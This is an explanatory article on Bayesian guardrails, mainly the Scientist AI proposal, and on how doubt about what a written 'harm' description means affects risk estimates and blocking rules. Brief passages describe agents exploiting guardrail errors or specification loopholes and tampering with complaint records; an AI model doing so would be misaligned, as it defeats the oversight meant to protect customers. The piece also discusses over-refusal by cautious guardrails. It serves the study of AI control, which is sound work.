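# Uncertainty about what "harm" means in Bayesian AI guardrails

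## What a Bayesian guardrail is and where the harm description enters

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that estimates the risk of an AI system's proposed action or answer and blocks it if the risk is too high. Companies already put such checks around AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by sending messages, running code or moving money. A Bayesian guardrail calculates the risk as a probability using Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The best-known proposal for one is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal.

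In these proposals, people describe in ordinary language which outcomes the guardrail should prevent. This harm description may be as short as one sentence, and two careful people may interpret it differently. In some of the proposals, the guardrail therefore treats the intended meaning as another unknown, assigns probabilities to the possible meanings, and decides cautiously, taking those meanings into account.

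### From evidence to a probability of harm

Suppose that an AI agent pays the bills of a small firm. An email arrives in a supplier's name with new bank details, and the agent proposes to pay the next invoice into the new account. Either the supplier has changed banks or a fraudster wrote the email. From experience the firm puts the chance of fraud in such cases at 5%. This is the prior, the probability before the new evidence comes in. The evidence is that the email demands payment by the end of the day. Say that 60% of fraudulent emails contain such a demand and 10% of genuine ones do. These two figures are likelihoods: the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

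P(fraud | same-day demand) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.030 / 0.125 = 0.24

The result of 24% is the posterior, the probability after the firm has taken the evidence into account. Whether the sender is a fraudster is a latent variable, meaning the firm never observes it directly and must infer it from the evidence.

A guardrail must also use the probabilities of the hypotheses to calculate the probability of harm. If the email is fraudulent, say, the firm loses its money for good in 90% of cases, and the bank recalls the payment in time in the other 10%. If the email is genuine, the payment still goes astray and the money is lost in 1% of cases. The probability of losing the money is then 0.24 × 0.90 + 0.76 × 0.01, or about 22%. Before anyone noticed the same-day demand, it was 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5%. With a threshold of 10%, the guardrail would have allowed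 the payment before the demand was noticed, but now blocks it.

The same sum works for any number of hypotheses. A theory, T, is a complete hypothesis about how the data arise, and it also gives a probability of harm for each action. For an action a and data D, the guardrail computes

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T)

where the sum runs over all the theories. People choose the threshold, according to how much risk they will tolerate. In the invoice case nobody needs to ask what harm is, since the firm either loses its money or keeps it. Most of the difficulty in what follows comes from cases where that is not so.

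### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the Scientist AI as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They envision it speeding up scientific research, helping people build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail for agents that others have built. The guardrail assesses whether each proposed action is likely to cause harm (Bengio, *Introducing LawZero*) and, if so, rejects it.

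The system that answers this question is non-agentic, which means it has no goals and does not choose its outputs to bring about a particular state of the world. A monitor with its own goals could skew its risk estimates to serve them. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares the ideal to a good simulator of the laws of physics, which has no stake in what it simulates.

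*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Software first rewrites the raw training text as a set of statements and marks each one as either a fact or a communication act, which is a record that somebody claimed something at a certain time and place. Most ordinary text falls under communication acts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio illustrates the difference with people who say that the Earth is flat. The data record that they said so, and the system has to find the best explanation, which may be that they belong to a group with false beliefs.

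Developers then train a neural network, the predictor Q, on the rewritten data. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), which approximates the Bayesian posterior probability that y is true. It can do this in a single pass or by averaging over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. These statements can raise or lower the estimate. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor not to acquire goals, mainly because training never rewards it for what happens in the world after people use its predictions.

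Finally, ordinary program code controls what the system releases. It uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely harm is if the system acts than if it abstains, and withholds the output when the difference exceeds a set threshold.

Like any neural network, the predictor will still make mistakes, and a capable agent may find them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately from its guardrail can find proposals that the guardrail gets wrong, much as users find jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safety training. Part of his remedy is for the predictor to output a measure of how reliable its estimate is, so that the guardrail can reject any question for which the estimate is unreliable.

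So far, the theory is much more developed than the implementation. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists requirements for rewriting the data but does not give a finished algorithm. Its central theorem shows that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harmful event with more than a set probability even with the guardrail in place. The theorem does not cover errors that arise simply from too little data or computing power. It also takes the specification of the harmful event as given, so it does not guarantee that the specification matches what people had in mind.

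Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had roughly 40 staff a year later. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that could attach to existing models, and it had not decided what its eventual product would be. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In September LawZero (2026) announced a much larger commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article of 10 November 2026 and the newest account of LawZero's progress, reports that it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Scientist AI is therefore still a design, and evidence about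 how it would handle an ambiguous harm description has to come from mathematics and from tests of other systems, mainly existing language models.

### The harm description as a safety specification

The Scientist AI belongs to a wider family of proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, Bengio among them, described the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system of this kind has three parts:

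- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which of those effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or some other certificate that people can audit.

In a Bayesian guardrail, the posterior over theories serves as the world model, and the harm description serves as the safety specification. The comparison of the harm probability with the threshold serves as the verifier, though it gives an estimate rather than the proof a strict verifier would give. The world model and verifier do not correct errors in the harm description, so even if both are perfect, the guardrail will approve a damaging action when the description does not count the damage as harm.

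A specification in the strict sense is formal. For example, a specification for a bank's AI agent might forbid moving more than $500 out of an account within 24 hours unless the holder has entered a confirmation code. A programmer can turn this rule into a function that takes a record of transactions and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Two programmers who do so will agree about every record, once they have settled details such as time zones. But the rule captures little of what the bank cares about. A swindler can take $499 a day without breaking it, and an agent can talk a pensioner into a ruinous loan without breaking it either.

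More rules would help, but Bengio and colleagues doubted in 2025 that rules could close the gap. They wrote that it appears impossible to state formally how right conduct differs from wrong without listing every case, and they compared the task to drafting laws without loopholes. They also warned that computing power makes small gaps worse, because an agent that searches widely for plans can turn a slight ambiguity in its safety instructions into a large departure from what people meant.

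So the bank might instead forbid the agent from doing anything that "causes serious harm to a customer". This covers the swindler, the pensioner and many cases that nobody at the bank has thought of, but the two programmers could no longer be counted on to agree.

Suppose the agent notices odd purchases on a customer's card and proposes to freeze the card over a weekend. The customer is travelling and, with the card frozen, cannot pay for a hotel and spends a night in a railway station. On Monday the bank lifts the freeze. The freeze did no serious harm if "serious" means lasting injury or heavy financial loss, but it did if a cold and frightening night is enough. People may also disagree about "causes", because the customer could have carried a second card and a thief may have made the odd purchases.

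Suppose an airline uses the same sentence for its own agent. After a cancellation, the agent proposes moving a passenger to a flight the next morning, although a rival airline has a seat free that evening. The passenger misses her father's funeral. She is in good health and the airline refunds her fare, so she has suffered no serious harm if harm is limited to health and property, but she clearly has if it includes the loss of something irreplaceable.

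More data about banks and airlines would not settle either case. Suppose the predictor assigns probability 1 to the passenger missing the funeral. The probability of serious harm is then 0 on the narrow interpretation and 1 on the wide one, and a figure in between could only reflect uncertainty about what "serious harm" means. In the invoice example, all the uncertainty was about facts, namely who had sent the email and whether the payment would then be lost for good. If a guardrail reports only a 30% probability of harm, that figure may reflect either kind of uncertainty or a mixture of the two.

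This is awkward for the Scientist AI in particular, because its predictor works with statements that are either true or false. "This action causes serious harm to a customer" is true or false only under some reading, meaning an interpretation of the harm description definite enough that each outcome either counts as harm or does not. The intended reading is the one that the people who wrote the description meant, and no dataset contains it as an observed fact. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that some topics, such as what people actually want, have no ground truth, only things that people have said, which often conflict.

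The design normally treats quantities of that sort as latent variables and infers them. The intended reading can be one of them, just as the identity of the email's sender was. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the meaning of a latent statement must rest on the broad pattern of the evidence, not just on the statement's wording. It is uncertain how far training will ensure this. Bengio said in his talk that he had arguments against the meanings of latent variables drifting during training but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested testing for drift by comparison with an ordinary language model. He treated the question of who should define right and wrong as a separate one, and regards it as a social choice to be made democratically if possible. Even if a guardrail correctly infers what the bank meant by "serious harm", it will not protect people from harms that the bank's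 definition leaves out.

When the predictor cannot tell whether an action is harmful, Bengio would have the guardrail block it. If the guardrail also blocked actions when the meaning of "serious harm" was in doubt, it could keep an agent from exploiting the difference between a narrow and a wide reading of the phrase. But it could also keep the bank from freezing stolen cards and the airline from rebooking anyone, since almost any action seriously harms a customer under some reading. Blocking actions that are harmless under the intended reading is over-refusal, and it can hurt people too, such as the customer whose stolen card stays active. Whether uncertainty over readings mostly protects against ambiguous wording or mostly causes over-refusal depends on how the guardrail combines the readings into a decision and where their probabilities come from. The source of the probabilities matters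 because a guardrail that gives the intended reading a probability near zero may be no safer than one that never considered it.

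## What it means to be uncertain about the intended meaning

A slightly longer version of the sum over theories keeps doubt about what will happen apart from doubt about what "serious harm" covers. Split each theory into a world hypothesis, w, which gives the probability of every outcome an action might have, and a reading, m, which sorts outcomes into those that count as harm and those that do not. The guardrail then adds up over all the pairs:

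P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(w, m | D) × P(outcome counts as harm under m | w, a)

The factor P(w, m | D) is the joint posterior probability, given the data D, that w describes the world correctly and m is the intended reading. Summing it over all world hypotheses for a fixed m gives the posterior probability of that reading. The other factor contains no uncertainty about meaning, because each reading classifies every outcome as harmful or not. This requires an outcome to include enough of the events leading up to it to show whether the agent caused it.

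### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about the words

Suppose the bank's agent proposes to put a pensioner's life savings into a fund that has a 30% chance of collapsing. Losing everything is serious harm on any sensible reading, so the probability of harm is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30. Now suppose the airline passenger will certainly miss her father's funeral, and the wide reading, under which this is serious harm, has a weight of 0.30. The probability of harm is also 1 × 0.30 = 0.30. Uncertainty about both the outcome and the meaning can give the same result, for example if she has a 60% chance of missing the funeral and the wide reading has a weight of 0.50.

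The fund's accounts would help the bank improve its estimate, while one clear answer from the people who wrote "serious harm" about what they meant could change the airline's figure from 0.30 to 0 or 1.

The two kinds of doubt also have different effects when the agent acts many times. If the bank's agent puts 1,000 pensioners into 1,000 unrelated funds of this sort, about 300 will lose their savings. If the airline's agent makes 1,000 passengers miss funerals, the expected number of people seriously harmed is also 300, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. The same intended meaning applies to every decision, so a mistake about it affects them all.

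The probability that "serious harm" includes an outcome and the probability that the outcome occurs can be estimated separately and multiplied only if the two are independent given the data. Say the bank's files contain an email in the compliance director's name, explaining that "serious harm" includes distress. The email is equally likely to be genuine or the work of an intruder. The probability that "serious harm" includes distress is 0.9 if the email is genuine and 0.1 if it is not. The agent proposes to reset customers' passwords, which will cause a customer great distress with probability 0.1 if there is no intruder and 0.8 if there is one. The joint probability that the reset causes distress and that distress counts as serious harm is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 8.5%. Multiplying the overall probability that distress counts (0.5) by the overall probability of distress (0.45)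 gives 22.5%, which is too high because distress is likely only if there is an intruder, and in that case it probably does not count.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give a simpler formula for an agent that can see the whole state of its environment. A theory predicts the next state, and a fixed function gives the probability that this state is harmful. The function can return values between 0 and 1, and they suggest that a language model might supply it, perhaps unreliably. If it returned 0.30 for the missed funeral, that number could be an average that a person or a neural network had already computed over different readings of "harm". The separate readings would then not appear in the calculation.

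### Is there an intended reading to be uncertain about?

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) defines a rule as ambiguous if two valid interpretations of it disagree about the meaning of a term. Such a pair is quick to check once found. Showing that a rule is unambiguous is harder, because it requires ruling out every such pair and showing that at least one valid interpretation exists.

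This is a good test of whether a description is unclear, but it covers several quite different situations. Each reading is weighted by the probability that it is the intended one, so the formula makes sense only if somebody intended one.

When a word has separate senses, which linguists call lexical ambiguity, the author usually intended one of them. Suppose a hospital tells its scheduling agent never to leave a transplant patient without a "biweekly" blood test. The word can mean twice a week or once every two weeks. The author almost certainly meant one of these, and the laboratory's rota or the hospital's other protocols would show which. The intended sense is a hidden fact, like the identity of the person who emailed the firm about its invoice. The case is harder if the author copied the sentence from another hospital's manual without noticing the two senses, because the only intended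 sense would then be that of whoever first wrote it, and that person may not have had one in mind either.

Vagueness is harder, because a vague word has borderline cases that further facts do not seem to settle. Suppose that serious harm includes heavy financial loss. For a customer of modest means, $40,000 is a heavy loss and $4 is not, but nobody can identify the dollar at which a loss becomes heavy, and it seems absurd that one dollar could make the difference. Philosophers have argued about this puzzle, the sorites paradox, since antiquity, and their answers bear directly on the formula.

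Epistemicism is the view that sharp boundaries exist but are unknown. Its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that a word like "heavy" has an exact cut-off, say at $2,316. He held that the cut-off depends on how all speakers use the word, in a way too intricate for anyone to trace, and that slightly different usage would have moved it. Someone who guessed $2,316 would therefore be right only by luck.

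This suits a Bayesian guardrail well. Each possible cut-off is a reading, exactly one is correct, and the weights are ordinary probabilities. The bank's staff need not have had a figure in mind, because the word they used, "heavy", already had a boundary. But if Williamson is right, no evidence about usage can reveal the exact cut-off, so the guardrail should never put all the weight on one figure. A predictor that became certain of $2,316 would be overconfident even if that figure were correct.

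Many philosophers find it implausible that "heavy" has a hidden boundary at an exact dollar. According to supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, a loss is heavy if it counts as heavy on every acceptable way of making the word precise, and not heavy if it counts as heavy on none. If it counts as heavy on only some of them, the claim that it is heavy is neither true nor false. If supervaluationism is correct, the bank did not intend any single sharp reading, and no reading has a probability of being the intended one.

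A guardrail could keep the same arithmetic but use the weights to measure the share of acceptable precise definitions of "heavy" that the loss meets. Dorothy Edgington reached similar numbers differently, by arguing that borderline claims are true to an intermediate degree and that these degrees obey the rules of probability. But the result would no longer be a risk, because a loss that is heavy to degree 0.30 is a middling loss that is certain to happen. A bank could reasonably treat that differently from a 30% chance of ruin, where the outcome is terrible but may not happen.

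Hartry Field proposed that someone who thinks a question has no determinate answer should have little confidence in either answer. A Bayesian predictor cannot represent this attitude, because its probabilities for a claim and its denial must add up to one.

Bengio and colleagues do not take a side on vagueness in their 2026 paper, but their design depends on whether vague statements are determinately true or false. Their argument for the predictor's accuracy covers only statements that are. They class "Red is the best color" as invalid and repair it by adding context, for example by saying that a named person prefers red. If Williamson is right, "this customer suffered a heavy loss" needs no repair. If Fine is right, it needs repair in borderline cases, and the bank might substitute "most of our risk committee would call this loss heavy". The substitute is much closer to having a truth value,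 but it is a prediction of what people would say, and the design was mainly meant to separate such predictions from claims about the world.

Descriptions also leave things out. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) approaches the problem through requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do, and treats incompleteness separately from ambiguity. Formal logic can help avoid ambiguity, but it does not fill in what the author left out. The bank's sentence contains no time limit, so it is unclear whether a loan that ruins a customer nine years later counts. The airline's sentence contains no baseline. The passenger is worse off than she would have been on the rival airline's evening flight but better off than if the agent had done nothing, and even a perfect definition of "serious" would not determine which comparison to make.

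Sometimes the person who wrote the definition knew the answer but thought it too obvious to write down, so the intended reading includes it. Often nobody thought of the question, and the nearest thing to an intention is the answer the authors would have given if asked. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* leaves room for this by suggesting that a definition of harm could refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. A hypothetical answer can stand in for the intended reading if it is stable, but it may not be. For example, the bank's staff might count the nine-year loan as harm after hearing about the ruined customer, but not after hearing how many useful loans the agent would have to refuse.

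Several people may also write a description together and mean different things by it. Suppose a committee of five at the bank agrees on the words "serious harm", but three members mean only injury and heavy loss, while two also mean distress. They may even have chosen the word "serious" because both sides could accept it. The committee then has no single intended reading, even though each member has one. It could adopt a procedure for producing one, such as following the majority or including anything that any member counts as serious harm. Data about the members' intentions can't settle which procedure it ought to adopt, because that is a question about authority.

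A predictor that ignores disagreement among the committee's members can become certain of something false. Suppose the members are split three to two in favour of the narrow reading. The bank asks randomly chosen members, 50 times in all, whether a case like the night in the railway station counts as serious harm, and gets 30 answers of "no" and 20 of "yes". The predictor considers only two hypotheses, that the whole committee meant the narrow reading or that it meant the wide one, and it treats contrary answers as slips that occur 10% of the time. Each "no" therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow reading by 9, and each "yes" divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, the predictor ends at 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of the whole committee having meant the narrow reading.

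This happens because the guardrail's hypotheses don't include the possibility that the members disagree. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that, in general, if the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on whichever candidates come closest to it. A guardrail can avoid this by including "the members meant different things" among its hypotheses, but it then needs a separate instruction about what to do if that hypothesis is correct.

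### How the proposal developed

Bengio mostly takes the intended meaning of "harm" for granted and writes about how to preserve it. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), he argued against having people label examples of harm, because an AI could too easily overfit, learning the peculiarities of the examples instead of the concept. He wanted the AI to consider all plausible interpretations of harm, given everything human culture has recorded about it. People might first clarify in ordinary language which kind of harm they care about, through a democratic process or with a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

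The same post argues that an AI is safe if it rejects every action that any plausible hypothesis predicts will cause major harm. The correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, so if it predicts major harm from an action, the AI will reject that action. Applied to meaning, the argument works only if a correct reading of "harm" exists and is among those considered. Bengio regarded a missing hypothesis as the serious danger and a spurious extra one as much less worrying, since it only makes the AI more conservative than it should be. That ranking makes sense for catastrophes, but it is less obviously right when a far-fetched reading of "harm" prevents a bank from freezing stolen cards.

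In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* included the idea in a general framework. In this framework, the safety specification may be a single specification, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, possibly learned, and the definitions of harm may be ambiguous. The framework separates the world model from the specification, just as the formula separates w from m.

In the Oracle paper of August 2024, Bengio and colleagues assume that somebody has specified harm, perhaps in natural language, and that the posterior over theories already contains any ambiguity about the specification. They then prove upper bounds on the probability of harm. The fifth of six open problems at the end of the paper is how to include this ambiguity in the posterior. They propose that an AI should learn to interpret sentences as formal random variables, quantities to which it can attach probabilities,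 and that a distribution over these interpretations should capture the ambiguity. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's blog post about the paper, repeats the proposal without adding a method. The paper's experiment, in which a simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options with random payoffs, did not test the proposal because harm was defined unambiguously as a payoff above a fixed number.

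In 2025 Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The Scientist AI checks an output or action that another AI proposes in three steps:

1. Interpretation check. The part of the system that generates theories produces a distribution over the plausible interpretations of the safety specification.
2. Risk assessment. The inference machine estimates the probability that the proposal violates at least one plausible interpretation.
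3. Decision. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the proposal.

For the frozen bank card, the interpretation check might return both the narrow and the wide reading of "serious harm". The risk assessment would cover both the chance that the freeze costs the customer a lot of money and the chance that it strands her somewhere overnight. After a rejection, a simpler AI with tighter limits could take over, or the guardrail could refer the case to a person. The paper is not quite consistent about the risk assessment. Elsewhere it describes the quantity as the expected probability of harm, which can be far lower than the probability of violating at least one reading.

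In the 2026 paper, designers specify a single harmful event in natural language, and Bengio and colleagues rely on the posterior to give weight to several interpretations of it. They replace the interpretation check with a property called semantic coverage. A predictor has this property for a class of questions if it does not "confidently exclude the intended reading" unless the data deductively warrant doing so. Any remaining ambiguity then appears as uncertainty in the predictor's output instead of a confident misreading.

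Semantic coverage is a weaker condition than understanding what the question's writer meant. A predictor that gives the wide reading of "serious harm" a weight of 0.30 has coverage whichever reading the airline intended. Coverage also differs from matching the Bayesian posterior, and the paper lists the two separately among the conditions for an accurate predictor. A network could reproduce the posterior accurately and still misread the question if the posterior gave "serious harm" a meaning the airline didn't intend.

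The predictor can rule out a reading only by deduction, so strong but inconclusive evidence for the narrow reading is not enough to rule out the wide one.

The definition of semantic coverage depends heavily on the word "confidently" but sets no numerical threshold for it. The paper does set thresholds for a related property, epistemic caution, which concerns how closely the predictor follows the posterior. At a level of 10%, for instance, the predictor fails if it reports a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%, or makes the mirror-image error near certainty. Without a similar threshold for semantic coverage, if the airline did intend the wide reading and the predictor gives it a weight of 2%, someone could argue that the predictor has not excluded that reading, but a weight that small might never stop an action.

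Bengio and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that training will produce semantic coverage given enough data and computation. They support this informally by pointing to the language abilities of existing models and to the many pieces of evidence that a hidden variable's meaning must fit. They recommend testing the assumption in any real implementation, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question. Such tests would catch a predictor that reacts to surface wording, but could miss one that consistently gives "serious harm" the same wrong meaning.

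### What an overseer can inspect

The texts differ in where they represent the possible readings of "harm", which determines what a person overseeing the guardrail can inspect. In the Oracle paper, each theory includes its own account of what counts as harm, so an overseer could in principle take the theory that predicts the most harm and check what it counts. But Bengio and colleagues expect a full theory to be too large for efficient calculation, and it would hardly be easier for a person to read. To find the probability of the wide reading, the overseer would also have to add up the posterior probabilities of all the theories that contain it.

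More data would not help to choose between some interpretations of "harm". The Oracle paper describes two theories that make the same predictions except that one is about harm occurring and the other is about harm being recorded. At the bank, these would be "a customer suffered serious harm" and "the complaints system logged serious harm". A person comparing the two would know immediately that the bank meant the first. But while the system works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the system loses a complaint, the data favour the theory about logging, which is the wrong one. The paper's result that the posterior converges on the truth does not apply here, because it requires every theory to predict different observations. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories under consideration, so that an AI can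 try to avoid the first act of tampering with the records.

Making the reading a separate, explicit variable, as the fifth open problem and the interpretation check of 2025 both suggest, lets an overseer see how much of the risk comes from uncertainty about meaning. For the missed funeral, the airline's overseer might see that the narrow reading has a weight of 0.70 and a harm probability of 0.01, and the wide reading a weight of 0.30 and a harm probability of 1. Almost all the risk then depends on whether the wide reading was intended, and the overseer can ask the people who wrote the description. The overseer can also remove an absurd reading, such as one that counts any delay as serious harm, or notice that a sensible one is missing.

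The readings on an explicit list are written in words, so they can be vague too. "Lasting injury or heavy financial loss" is clearer than "serious harm", but "lasting" and "heavy" still have borderline cases, and a list with an entry for every possible cut-off would be too long for a person to use. In practice, an explicit variable can show the large differences between readings, while the small ones remain hidden in each entry's harm probability.

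In the 2026 design, the possible readings of "harm" need not appear anywhere. The predictor returns one probability for the harmful event, and an overseer who sees 0.30 cannot tell whether it reflects the case of the pensioner's fund or that of the funeral. The system can give a partial view of the readings by returning the Explainer's intermediate statements along with its answer. One of them might be "the airline meant 'serious harm' to include losing something irreplaceable". But Bengio and colleagues require such a statement only about whether people's claims are true, so the Explainer need not mention a disputed meaning. They also concede that the network could hold beliefs that are never put into words.

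An overseer could still examine the readings separately by asking more questions, since the predictor accepts any valid statement as context. The overseer would ask for the probability that the airline meant the wide reading, and then for the probability of harm given that it did and given that it did not. If these probabilities are 0.30, 0.97 and 0.01, the rules of probability require an overall probability of harm of 0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 0.30. If the predictor had reported 0.05 overall, at least one of its probabilities would be wrong. The check works only for readings that the overseer thinks to ask about.

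With the same joint posterior, all three arrangements give the same average probability of harm, because each computes the same sum. They differ when a guardrail has to do something other than average, such as block an action that is dangerous under even one plausible reading. Applying that rule requires the harm probability under each reading, and a predictor that returns only the total doesn't provide it.

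## Rules for combining the readings into one decision

Suppose an electricity company has an AI agent that writes to customers who have fallen behind on their bills. The harm description forbids any action that "causes serious harm to a customer". The agent proposes to warn one customer that the company will disconnect her in ten days. She has little money and is prone to panic attacks, and the guardrail considers three readings of "serious harm":

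- Reading A covers only bodily injury. It has a weight of 0.70, and the warning leads to harm of this kind with probability 0.001.
- Reading B also covers heavy financial loss, which she might suffer by taking out a ruinous loan to pay the bill. It has a weight of 0.25 and a harm probability of 0.10.
- Reading C also covers marked distress. It has a weight of 0.05 and a harm probability of 0.90.

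The readings are nested, so whatever counts as serious harm under A also counts under B, and whatever counts under B also counts under C. For simplicity, suppose the weights are given and the guardrail has only one world hypothesis, so its theories differ only in their readings. The company has set the threshold at 0.2, so the warning is acceptable if the company meant A or B, but not if it meant C.

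The papers by Bengio and colleagues contain five rules for deciding such a case, which do not all give the same decision here. In the formulas below, p(m) is the weight of reading m, h(m) is the probability that the action leads to harm under m, and c is the threshold.

### Averaging and the any-reading rule

The averaging rule uses the sum from the previous section. The guardrail blocks the action if

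Σ p(m) × h(m) > c

For the warning, the sum is 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.071, so the guardrail allows it.

In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues present this average as a safety advantage of Bayesian methods. The guardrail estimates the expected probability of harm across the plausible interpretations instead of committing to a single one, which might contain a loophole. They add that the guardrail can reject an action that is dangerous under only some interpretations, if those are plausible enough.

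A reading whose weight is below the threshold can never block an action by itself, because a harm probability cannot exceed 1 and so a reading cannot add more than its own weight to the average. Even if the warning were certain to cause marked distress, the average would rise only to 0.076.

In the three-step procedure from the same paper, Bengio and colleagues instead use the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation. This gives the any-reading rule, under which the guardrail blocks the action if

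P(the outcome is harm under at least one plausible reading | a, D) > c

When readings are nested, violating at least one of them is the same as violating the widest. If C is plausible, the probability of violating at least one plausible reading is 0.90, nearly 13 times the average, and the guardrail blocks the warning. If C is not plausible, the probability is 0.10 and the guardrail allows the warning. The weights only determine which readings are plausible, so if C qualifies, it counts as much with a weight of 0.05 as with 0.60.

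The paper gives no cut-off for plausibility, so the rule does not settle the case. A developer could settle it by accident through the way they generate the readings. Suppose the guardrail draws ten readings at random according to their weights and treats only those as plausible. The draws will include C about 40% of the time, so the company could get different decisions about identical warnings.

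Just before the three steps, the paper gives a looser version, in which the guardrail objects if harm is plausible under "any reasonable interpretation" of the safety goals. This is close to the any-reading rule if "any" means "at least one". If it means "every", the guardrail would allow the warning, because bodily injury is so unlikely.

Averaging estimates the probability that the action does what the description's writers wanted to prevent. The any-reading rule estimates the probability that it does something a reasonable reader of the description could call harm. The any-reading probability is at least as high as the average if the plausible readings include every reading with nonzero weight. A developer who followed one passage of the paper could therefore build a much stricter guardrail than a developer who followed the other.

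### Rules that look for a cautious reading

In the Oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people to show what averaging can miss. Each member has a different theory, the data support all the theories equally, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging amounts to letting the members vote, which works if most of them agree with the member who is right. If that member is in the minority, the vote can badly underestimate the risk. The committee could instead adopt the highest estimate any member gives, which is always at least as high as the correct one.

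Some theories are more plausible than others, and a rule that always adopted the highest estimate of harm would let the least plausible theory block every action. The paper therefore takes into account, in two ways, how well the data support each theory.

The weighted-maximum rule finds the reading with the largest product of weight and harm probability. It then sets the weight aside and compares that reading's harm probability with the threshold:

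m* = the reading with the largest p(m) × h(m)

Block if h(m*) > c

For the warning, the products are 0.0007 for A, 0.025 for B and 0.045 for C. The rule selects C, whose harm probability is 0.90, and the guardrail blocks the warning. In his blog post about the paper, Bengio describes the method as a search for "cautious but plausible hypotheses".

A small change in the weights can reverse the decision. If C's weight fell from 0.05 to 0.02 and A's rose to 0.73, C's product would be 0.018, which is less than B's. The rule would then select B, so the rule's estimate would drop from 0.90 to 0.10 and the guardrail would allow the warning. The average would fall only from 0.071 to 0.044.

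The candidate-set rule ranks the readings from the most to the least probable and keeps a reading if its weight is large enough compared with the total so far:

Keep m if p(m) ≥ α × (the weight of m plus the weights of all readings ranked above it)

Block if the highest h(m) among the readings kept exceeds c

The developer chooses α, a number above 0 and at most 1. The top-ranked reading always stays. B stays if 0.25 ≥ α × 0.95, or α is at most about 0.26, and C stays if α is at most 0.05. At α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A and B, estimates the risk at 0.10 and allows the warning. At α = 0.04, it keeps all three readings, estimates the risk at 0.90 and blocks the warning.

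Choosing the candidates doesn't involve the harm probabilities, so the same candidates apply to every action the agent proposes until new data arrive, and an overseer could review them once. Under the weighted-maximum rule, a reading's product depends on the action, so a reading that matters for one action may not matter for the next.

The candidate-set rule resembles the any-reading rule with an explicit cut-off for plausibility. The two rules give the same result if they keep the same readings and those readings are nested. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose one reading covers only bodily injury and another covers only financial loss, and an action has a 15% chance of causing each but never causes both. The highest probability of harm under a single reading is 15%, so the candidate-set rule allows the action at a threshold of 20%. The probability of harm under at least one reading is 30%,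 so the any-reading rule blocks it.

### What the guarantees require

If the company did mean C, the true probability of serious harm is 0.90, and the average of 0.071 is far too low. Bengio and colleagues wanted an estimate that is unlikely to be lower than the probability under the true theory. Their paper has three results about such estimates, and they state them for complete theories, which correspond to the three readings in this example.

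The result for the weighted-maximum rule, Proposition 3.3, holds that after enough data, the harm probability of the selected theory is at least as high as that of the true theory. It has four conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The theories can be put in a list, which may be infinite, and the true theory is on it with a prior above zero.
- No two theories predict the same distribution of observations.
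- The amount of data has passed some number N.

Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has a larger weight than any other. If the rule then selects a different theory, that theory has a smaller weight but at least as large a product of weight and harm probability, so its harm probability must be higher than the true theory's.

The conditions are hard to meet for a guardrail that is uncertain about meaning. The agent's letters affect which customers complain and what they complain about, so the company's data are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Two readings may also predict the same data, as the previous section showed with harm and recorded harm. Nobody can tell from the proposition whether the data have passed N. If the company meant C, the data have not passed N, since C has the smallest weight of the three. The estimate of 0.90 is still high enough in this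 case, but if C's weight were 0.02, the rule would select B and estimate 0.10.

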